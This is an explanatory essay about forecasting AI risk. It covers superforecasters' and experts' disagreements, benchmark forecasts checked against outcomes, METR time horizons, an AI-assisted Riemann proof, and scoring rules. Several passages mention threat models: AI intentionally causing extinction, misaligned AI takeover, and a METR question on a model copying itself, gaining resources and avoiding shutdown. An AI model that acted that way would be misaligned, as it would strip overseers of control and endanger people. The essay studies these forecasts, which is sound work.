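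The participants' forecasts are weaker evidence that they would stay apart whatever happens. They forecast each event separately, so nobody knows how their estimates would change if several surprises came together. They may also be poor judges of their own reactions. Concerned participants mostly didn't expect new AI policies to change their estimates much, but several later lowered their estimates because of policy news. Their median estimate if two deadly AI events happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, and 17% when they spent about an hour on a version of it.

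### Agreement about the next thousand years

Over longer periods, the two groups look much less opposed. The sceptics gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The survey defined powerful AI as AI that beats human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

Their estimates of some very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years, such as extinction or a halving of the population, were also close, at 30% and 40%. But the groups expected such outcomes at very different times:

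| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |

The figures for each group don't add up exactly to its thousand-year total because they are medians.

The researchers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the concerned group's median answer was 2045. The sceptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". The sceptics expected powerful AI by 2100 but another 350 years of human control after that. They thought the last few per cent of tasks might need people for a long time, as with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI and then not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

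The 2100 deadline falls between 2045 and 2450, so some of the gap comes from disagreement about whether the dangerous period starts before then. But the dates are hard to interpret because it is unclear when AI would count as the main force. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether it would count if people followed the advice of AI systems that served their interests.

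The two groups disagreed about more than timing. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. Concerned participants thought that an advanced AI with almost any goal would seek resources and treat people as an obstacle. The sceptics agreed that this was possible, but saw no reason to think harmful goals were much more likely than harmless ones. However, the sceptics gave a higher chance that people would misuse AI in ways that greatly reduce human wellbeing, at 4% against the concerned group's 2%.

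### Economists also disagree more about effects than pace

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a larger study of economists, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked the economists how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, and how fast the US economy would grow in each case. Disagreement about growth under a given pace of progress accounted for 16.1% of the total variance in the forecasts for 2030, and disagreement about the pace accounted for only 0.3%. Nearly all the rest came from individual economists' uncertainty about their own answers.

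The raw forecasts help explain why pace mattered so little. An economist at the lower quartile gave rapid progress a 6.7% chance, and one at the upper quartile gave it 20%. But the median growth forecast was 2% with slow progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Moving 13 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid therefore adds less than 0.2 points of growth. When economists all assumed moderate progress, their growth forecasts differed by 0.8 points between the quartiles.

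Karger and colleagues present this as evidence against Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about the AI rather than the economics. They concede that some apparent disagreement about economics may really be about AI, because two economists may picture different machines when they read "rapid". They think the effect is small, because the economists seem, from their written explanations, to have understood the scenarios in much the same way.

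The participants in the 2023 project also disagreed about what very fast economic growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, and the sceptics gave a 2% chance. Ten of the 22 thought such growth would mean a higher risk, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four thought it made no difference. Some saw it as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was close.

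Still, the economists' result probably understates how much disagreement about pace matters for catastrophe, because forecasts of catastrophe vary more with pace than forecasts of growth do. Experts on the LEAP panel thought catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress, whereas economists expected growth to be less than twice as high.

### Two histories to start from

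The two groups started from different histories, and this explanation is the most relevant to the choice between base rates and crowds. The sceptics tended to start from a world that usually changes slowly, in which a sudden end to humanity would be very strange. The concerned group started from what happened to other species, such as large mammals, when more capable humans arrived. Both are outside views, so the argument was partly about which reference class to use, and facts about current AI systems can't settle that.

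The groups also disagreed about which outcome needed explaining. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi observed that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people list the things that must go right for humanity to survive and multiply those. If three independent steps each have a 50% chance, the risk of extinction is 12.5% when all three are needed for extinction and 87.5% when all three are needed for survival. Two people can therefore be equally careful at every step and still reach very different forecasts because they set up the problem differently.

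Some people in the concerned group did not rely on the species comparison. They said AI would change the world so much that base rates were little help, and they preferred to reason about how AI works. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see real systems behave dangerously. They conceded that no reference class is perfect, while the concerned group conceded that many people had wrongly predicted huge changes from new technology.

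This explanation seems the most plausible, but it is also the least tested. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred it from what participants wrote and said. They didn't measure anyone's general outlook before the project or check whether it predicted the person's estimate. The explanation also leaves open why someone finds one history more natural than the other.

### Networks, personality and loyalty

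Social ties may be part of the reason. The XPT's experts were far more likely than its superforecasters to have attended effective altruism meetups, and the concerned group in 2023 came largely through the same movement. People who share friends, employers and reading lists are likely to share assumptions too, which could easily have widened the starting gap.

Selection into different social networks doesn't show which side is wrong. People might worry about AI because their peers do, or seek out those peers because they already worry. Superforecasters have their own community and habits, including a respect for base rates that served them well on questions about elections and wars. Selection also does little to explain why the debate failed, unless the same networks led people to discount what outsiders told them.

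Each group said it would learn most from its own side changing its mind, which is some evidence that the division into camps helped keep the gap open. Rosenberg and colleagues think the groups answered this way mainly because people expect those whose reasoning they trust to change their minds only for good reasons. It could instead be that people simply follow their peers. Some XPT participants suspected that strong team loyalties had made people stubborn, and the 2023 project sorted everyone into two opposing camps from the start. Its moderators had to step in a few times when discussions turned combative. A third set of forecasters, debating the same questions without being on a side, would have helped to show how much the camps mattered.

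Personality may also help explain why the gap persisted. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, which suggests they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. But nobody gave the participants a personality test, and the extra time the sceptics spent doesn't show that their forecasts were right.

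### The early cruxes by December 2026

Most of the questions run until 2030, but events are already relevant to a few of them. AI systems have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. The sceptics had given this a 20% chance by 2030, and the concerned group had given it 10%. If both groups react as they predicted, the gap between their medians will be about a sixth smaller than if AI had not solved such problems. Nearly all of the difference would come from the concerned group, whose median would be 20% instead of 24%, while the sceptics' would be 0.12% instead of 0.1%.

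The most informative question for sceptics was whether the median XPT superforecaster would, in 2030, put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. There has been some movement in that direction, since superforecasters on the LEAP panel have sharply raised their expectations of how much AI will change society. But most of them expect AI's effect on the United States to be positive, and expecting larger effects is very different from giving extinction a 5% chance.

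The METR question is harder to settle early. It could resolve "yes" at any time, but only if an evaluator concluded that a model can copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. A model that only escaped from a test would not be enough. The question can't resolve "no" until the end of 2030, and most of the expected convergence between the two groups would come from a "no".

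## Forecasts of AI checked against what happened

Most of the cruxes can't resolve before 2030, but the XPT also included questions about the near future. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, covering AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the outcomes with participants' 2022 predictions.

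### AI progress outran both groups

The organisers had asked how well AI would do on three tests and when it would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results. For a test score, this is presumably the probability of a score at least that high, since the probability of any exact score would be close to zero.

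| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so by more on every measure. Their median date for Olympiad gold was 2035.

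Giving 10% to something that then happens isn't proof of a mistake, because one in ten such things should happen. Four such results are stronger evidence of one. The four weren't independent, however, because the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all of them, and anyone who failed to expect it was likely to be wrong four times. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur, and the experts' a chance of about 1 in 500, which would favour the experts by a factor of 65. Counted as a single surprise, the results favour the experts by a factor of between two and four.

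### Climate technology disappointed both groups

Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. They may have been more accurate about AI because they knew more about language models, or because they tend to expect fast progress in their own field and AI happened to progress quickly in those years. Four closely related results are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

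Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been around the 3rd percentile of XPT participants.

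The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Two rules that needed no forecaster

The institute also compared participants' forecasts with those of two mechanical rules. "No change" predicts that a quantity will stay where it is, and "extend the trend" predicts that it will keep moving at its recent pace. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule.

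The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There is weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but it did not beat a forecast that extended the trend.

This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of history and crowds, since both rules are very simple outside views. The results suggest that an individual should start from the trend and depart from it only for a good reason. A crowd seems to be about as accurate as the trend, and it can also answer questions that have no trend.

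However, the mix of questions helped the rules. Many of the 38 were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Take ten questions about rare events, such as attacks with biological weapons, each with a true chance of 3%. "No change" gives them all 0%, while a well-informed forecaster gives them all 3%. If the events are independent, there is a 74% chance that none of them happens. "No change" then gets a perfect Brier score of 0, and the forecaster gets a slightly worse 0.0018. The forecaster scores better only in the other 26% of cases.

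A "no change" forecast puts the probability of human extinction at zero every year, and it will be right every year until extinction happens. The success of "no change" over three years is therefore no reason to start an estimate of AI risk from zero.

### "No change" on AI alone

Predicting "no change" works poorly for AI benchmarks, because a record score can't fall and the forecast is right only if nobody beats it. In 2022, this rule would have implied a zero chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while superforecasters put the chance at 2.3%. AI did reach that level, so the rule would have been even less accurate than the superforecasters.

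A survey by the AI Digest provides more measures for checking the rule. Starting in December 2024, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The forecasts and outcomes below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The "no change" column shows the latest value given for the start of the survey, including the higher scores OpenAI announced for its o3 model while the survey was open.

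| Measure | "No change" | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
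| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The crowd beat "no change" on all five benchmarks and on revenue. It lost only on public opinion, which barely moved.

These 421 people were an unusual crowd. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their good benchmark forecasts do not necessarily support those views. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. Forecasters who expect the same test scores next year can still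 disagree about how close those scores bring AI to human ability.

Revenue was the largest miss, and extending the trend would not have prevented it. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was part of the problem because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December. Epoch AI puts the correct figure at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, as they thought it had been doing. Tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8 times, to $30.4 billion.

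Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. She wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had predicted revenue of about $17 billion and had expected too much progress on almost every benchmark. She noted that this is the opposite of the usual belief that people underestimate test scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

### A forecast for 2030 that came true within weeks

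The LEAP panel's forecasts of coding ability proved too low almost immediately. In November and December 2025, the panel predicted the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that this set contained only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts had forecast 14% for 2026, or about two problems, and 33% for 2030, or five. Their forecast for 2026 was too low by three problems, which made it four years too slow. On a benchmark this small, a modest improvement can look like a leap.

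### Which trend to extend

METR's time horizon is a better test of the trend rule because it has no maximum score. It is the length of software task that an AI model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In spring 2026 the LEAP panel forecast the longest horizon that any model would reach at 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April.

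The table shows the panel's medians alongside the mechanical rules. *METR Time Horizons* gives two growth rates: METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months and a newer one of about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months).

| Method | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| "No change" | 1.5 hours |
| Public (median) | 3 hours |
| Trend, doubling every seven months | 3.4 hours |
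| Experts (median) | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters (median) | 3.5 hours |
| Trend, doubling every 3.6 months | 7.5 hours |

The forecasts from experts and superforecasters almost exactly matched the slower trend, whether or not they calculated it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR reported on 8 May, while the survey was still open, that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

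*METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Progress had not slowed by 20 November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon also doubled at that rate after May, it would have passed ten hours by late November, about three times the panel's forecast. This is only an extrapolation from one unusually capable model, but if it is right, AI had already passed eight hours, which the median superforecaster expected in 2028 and the median expert in 2030.

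Cotra chose a faster trend and came closer. In January 2026, when the longest horizon at 50% success was 4 hours and 49 minutes, she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. A month later, having joined METR, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software forecasts already seemed much too conservative. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, not far above her first forecast. If the January horizon had doubled every seven months from the middle of that month, it would have reached 13 hours by 20 November, compared with 34 hours if it had doubled every 3.6 months.

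The 27-hour figure is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the figures for how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that applies to the newest figure, the horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, a range that includes both trends, so forecasts of the growth rate are easier to check than forecasts of the level.

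The longer trend had more data behind it, but extrapolating the recent one gave the more accurate forecast. Nobody could have been sure of that in April, and a forecaster who always prefers the most recent trend will sometimes mistake a brief spurt for a lasting change.

### What the benchmarks leave out

The tasks behind these horizons have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two other tasks that required judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

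Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He finds that, at 80% success, benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a ten-hour horizon on the benchmark would mean about 18 minutes of real work. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies.

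The error on METR's measure is therefore good evidence that the panel underestimated progress on well-defined software tasks, but weaker evidence that they underestimated what AI can do in an ordinary office or laboratory.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that LEAP experts surveyed in August and September 2025 gave AI a 10% chance of solving another or substantially helping to solve one by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

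On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the day after the announcement.

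A proof does not settle the LEAP question automatically. Murphy and colleagues give the terms:

- The Clay Mathematics Institute must credibly report that AI found a solution, or that people found one and testify to substantial help from AI.
- Help counts as substantial if most of a panel of five mathematicians in the field agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible to produce without AI.
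- Without a credible report from the Clay institute, the answer is no.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the announcement of a formally verified proof "a moment of enormous historic significance". It does not mention Claude or describe the AI's part in the proof, and it leaves the prize decision to a deliberately unhurried process.

Some panellists with low forecasts had argued that the prize rules made a "yes" by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, because at least two years must pass between publication and an award. The only award so far came more than seven years after publication. But the LEAP question requires only a report that someone has found a solution, not an award. With four years left, a "yes" by 2030 now looks very likely. A "yes" by the end of 2027 is less certain, because it depends on how soon the Clay institute reports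 on the AI's contribution and the five mathematicians give their verdict.

If the answer for 2030 is yes, the median expert's forecast of 20% will get a Brier score of 1.28, and the quarter of experts who gave 50% or more will get 0.5 or better. One result like this can't show that the panel was badly calibrated.

Many of the panellists who gave low answers started from the historical record of one solution in 25 years, or a chance of about 4% a year that anyone, with or without AI, solves another problem. Counting from September 2025, that rate gives a 9% chance by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The median expert gave almost the same chances for the first two dates, 10% and 20%. Starting from history or from the crowd would therefore have led to nearly the same forecast for 2030, and both were too low at a time when AI was changing how quickly people solve such problems.

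Panellists with high forecasts mostly ignored the base rate. They cited AI's Olympiad medals and a January 2025 remark by the chief executive of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Later reports identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem. One expert with a low forecast cited the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. In this case, evidence about what AI could already do was a better guide than the 25-year record or an eminent mathematician's judgment.

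Metaculus' stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), asks when an AI system, operating independently, will solve one and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. In mid-2026 the median forecast among 17 forecasters was December 2035. The Riemann proof probably doesn't count under these terms because of Alpöge's guidance, so these forecasters could still turn out to be right.

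### When a surprise about ability matters for harm

Crowds underestimated AI at mathematics, coding and computer security. They overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, and how much Americans would come to worry about technology. One explanation is that software can improve within months, while industrial plants and public opinion take longer to change. Developers can also train AI by trial and error most easily where a computer can check the answer, as Newsroom America notes of coding and mathematics. Revenue doesn't fit this pattern, because it depends on millions of people and companies deciding to pay, yet it grew much faster than the crowd expected.

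In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges to explain why he expected self-driving taxis to spread slowly from city to city, even if the technology became very good. Some harms also depend on adoption, since AI can't bring down a power grid by mistake until someone has connected it to one.

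The forecasting errors that come closest to a catastrophic risk are in biology. Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast whether OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025. One way to reach "high" was for a model to give people with basic training meaningful help in creating such a threat. The median forecast was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Forecasters did better on computer security and on models acting autonomously. They gave 60% and 65% to increases from "low" to "medium", and both increases happened.

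Many respondents had reasoned that AI would struggle to invent a truly new kind of weapon. Epoch AI thinks they were probably right about that but underestimated how much AI could help non-experts with existing threats. The Forecasting Research Institute published a study, *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, in July 2025. Epoch AI describes a study from that year in which superforecasters and biology experts also drastically underestimated how much AI could help.

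This kind of surprise should change an estimate of harm more than an Olympiad medal does. If a lack of skill is the main thing preventing biological attacks, and AI makes ten times as many people capable of one, the yearly chance of an attack rises almost tenfold, assuming the same small share of them want to attack. If the main obstacle is getting materials, or if developers' filters stop the models from helping, the risk may hardly change. OpenAI's rating describes what a model can do, so it doesn't show how often anyone will use it to cause harm.

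The XPT participants' answers suggest how much they should revise their forecasts of extinction from AI when AI's abilities surprise them. Even when the organisers asked them to assume AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of such an extinction by 2100 was half what the experts gave without that assumption.

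## Whether a track record shows whose risk estimate to trust

The most accurate XPT participants did not agree with each other about AI risk, so their accuracy does not give us a single estimate to use. Once the first 38 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of each risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

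### What 38 questions can detect

A real link could still exist, because the test was weak. If it covered 100 people, a correlation would have to reach about 0.2 to count as statistically significant. Luck also affects anyone's score on a few dozen questions, and this makes a real link look smaller than it is:

measured correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill. If it is 20%, a true correlation of 0.8 between skill and low risk estimates would show up as 0.36, which the institute would almost certainly have noticed. A true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.13, which it would usually have missed. The result is good evidence that accurate forecasters don't share one view of AI risk, but it can't rule out a modest tendency for them to give higher or lower risk estimates.

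The mix of questions may also have hidden a link between accuracy and concern about AI. People who give low probabilities to everything dramatic scored well on rare events that did not happen, while people who expected fast progress scored well on the AI benchmarks. If the first group worries less about AI and the second worries more, the two effects could cancel out. More questions resolve in 2030, when the institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction.

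*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* gives reasons to trust superforecasters anyway. People who are too pessimistic about catastrophes are especially likely to become experts on them, and the work may never correct their pessimism. There is no obvious reason for people who are too optimistic about catastrophes to enter forecasting tournaments and do well. Superforecasters who were too optimistic in general would find out when their forecasts failed. The superforecasters had also heard the experts' arguments before giving their final answers.

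A track record can reveal general optimism, but it is weaker evidence about how well someone forecasts rare disasters. If a superforecaster gives a 0.1% chance to events that really have a 1% chance, one will happen only about once in 100 questions, and few people answer 100 questions of that kind. Tournaments may even favour forecasters who underestimate these risks, since most dramatic events don't happen in most years.

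### Good forecasters with opposite answers

In the XPT, the participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower risk estimates than the rest. If people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting events, this favours the low estimates.

Samotsvety's record supports the opposite conclusion. The group invited most of its members for their strong results on public forecasting sites, and a few are also superforecasters. Samotsvety (2022) published the combined answers of 11 members and separate figures for the five who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining.

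| Question | All 11 | The five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over by 2100, if no other catastrophe comes before such AI exists | 25% | 14% | 3% to 91.5% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4% to 98% |
| AGI arrives within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10% to 70% |

To combine the answers, the group dropped the highest and the lowest and took the geometric mean of the odds for the rest.

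None of these outcomes is the same as extinction by 2100, and the question about existential catastrophe has no deadline. Still, differences in definition can't explain the whole gap between Samotsvety and the XPT. Both groups forecast AGI using almost the same definition. In the survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, while Samotsvety gave it a 32% chance by 2042.

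Samotsvety's members had also prepared differently. Most had at least skimmed Joe Carlsmith's report on AI systems that seek power, and the group discussed it section by section over several weeks. About five had some expertise in AI. The member who published the group's forecasts would trust them over a superforecaster panel's, but admits to bias. The members' record on elections and wars can't show whether their preparation made the estimates better or moved them closer to Carlsmith's.

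Samotsvety's members also disagreed with each other, despite their good record. In October 2024 the group gave a 10% chance that AI would cause more than a million deaths in a single year within the next ten, based on six answers of 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. This forecast can at least be scored in 2034, but a decade without such a year would be weak evidence, favouring the 1% answer over the 40% answer by a factor of only 0.99/0.6, or 1.65.

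### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a very long track record would not show whose risk estimate to trust. They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F knows the true probability of every event and always reports it. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so it gives 1% to an event with a one-in-a-million chance, which makes it useless for judging extinction risks. They ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of the better average score.

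Their answer is on the order of a hundred million under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score. A footnote sketches the derivation, and filling in the numbers for the logarithmic score gives:

1. Suppose the true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1. Only 1% of events then have a true probability below 1%, so F and G differ on one question in 100.
2. On those questions G's errors are less than one percentage point. F's average score is better by only about 0.0025.
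3. Over all questions, F's advantage is a hundredth of that, or 0.000025.
4. Luck matters far more. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so an average over *N* questions typically strays by √(0.1/*N*).
5. For F to win 95% of the time, the advantage has to be about 1.645 times that amount. This requires *N* = 1.645² × 0.1/0.000025², or about 430 million.

The number of questions needed grows in proportion to 1/*ε*⁴, where *ε* is the lowest forecast that G will give. If *ε* is 0.01, that means a hundred million questions. With the Brier score, the number grows in proportion to 1/*ε*⁶ and reaches a trillion, because the score squares G's errors and so reduces small ones to almost nothing.

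These figures are so large because they assume that F and G forecast different events. Most of the luck in step 4 comes from one of them happening to get easier questions or more favorable outcomes. If they answer the same questions, that luck cancels out wherever their forecasts agree. About a thousand questions with true probabilities below 1% would then be enough, which means roughly 100,000 questions in all.

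Larger errors take fewer forecasts to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose real chances are one in a million. If 1% were right, there would be a 95% chance that at least one event would happen, so if none did, that would be strong evidence that the forecaster's figures were too high. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call this kind of overestimate "simply empirically undetectable".

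In practice they are still right about AI. Few of the XPT's 38 resolved questions concerned events that rare. A forecaster who answered 300 questions about coups and epidemics would learn whether she overestimates those risks, but that may have little to do with how she judges the risk of extinction from AI.

### Does scoring push estimates up?

Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says zero receives an infinite penalty if the event happens, which no other forecasts can offset. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster with only a vague idea of the risk should therefore report the high end of her range. The table shows how much worse various forecasts score on average than a forecast of 1% when the true chance is 1%.

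| Forecast | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0% | Infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.014 |
| 1.9% | 0.003 |
| 10% | 0.071 |

If the true probability of an event is 1%, forecasts of 0.1% and 1.9% are both wrong by 0.9 percentage points. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, though, the lower forecast loses about five times as much on average, compared with a forecast of 1%. If the event happens, the lower forecast scores −6.9 and the higher one scores −4.0. If it doesn't happen, both score almost zero.

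But forecasters usually describe disagreement about tiny risks in multiples, and by that measure the pattern reverses. If the true risk is 1%, a forecast of 10% is ten times too high and one of 0.1% is ten times too low, but the score penalizes the overestimate five times as much. It penalizes underestimates more mainly when they are close to zero.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. Her best report is the mean, 0.505%. On a scale of multiples, the midpoint is 0.1%, so her report looks inflated. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in another footnote that the rule rewards reporting the mean, and they suggest that the median may be closer to what people think of as a true belief. But the mean is the right number for making decisions, because if half of such risks are 1% and half are 0.01%, 0.505% of the disasters will happen.

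### When the question changes the answer

All this assumes that forecasters have a definite number in mind, which the general public apparently doesn't. When the Forecasting Research Institute switched from percentages to odds and gave different examples, the public's median estimate of human extinction by 2100 fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million. Grace and colleagues cite the result as a reason for caution about surveys like their own.

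Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes a related difficulty that psychologists have known about for decades. People mostly treat a very unlikely event as if it had no chance of happening, but they give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. People have to think about extinction to answer a survey about it, so the survey may raise the estimates it is meant to measure.

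The institute planned to test some remedies, such as asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, like being struck by lightning, or having people forecast events in simulated worlds, where researchers know the true probabilities. A commenter suggested asking first for the rough size, say between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a figure. Another suspected that people were picturing the wrong outcome. Cutting the population below 5,000 means killing 99.99994% of humanity, and many forecasters may have been thinking of something closer to 99%.

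Morris reports that some advocates of the precautionary principle see unreliable numbers as a reason for caution. They argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger. The first commenter replied that the errors probably run mostly upward, since people who mean one in 100 million are likely to say one in 100,000, and rarely the reverse. If so, the precautionary rule would raise estimates that were already too high. Nobody has shown that superforecasters or experts err this way.

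The problem extends beyond extinction. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a structured procedure for questioning experts to help estimate the yearly harm from AI-assisted attacks. It warns that intuition is a poor guide to extreme events, even though rare and very costly attacks may account for much of the expected damage.

### The case for keeping these numbers out of policy

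Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not act on probabilities of AI extinction without seeing the evidence for them, just as nobody would act if the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years and gave no evidence. They object to using these probabilities in public policy, but not to academics or companies making such forecasts.

A government that restricts what people do owes them a reason they can examine. This matters most when a policy imposes large burdens and some people bear more of them than others. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, would hurt the companies and researchers who rely on open models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in a liberal democracy, the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

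A forecaster could justify a risk estimate with past cases, but some people think no past case is close enough to AI. She could also deduce the estimate from a theory. For asteroids, scientists can use nuclear test data to work out how big an impact would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests. The nearest equivalent for AI is to guess how much computing a human brain does and assume AGI needs about as much. Even if that guess were right, we couldn't infer from it whether people would lose control of the AGI.

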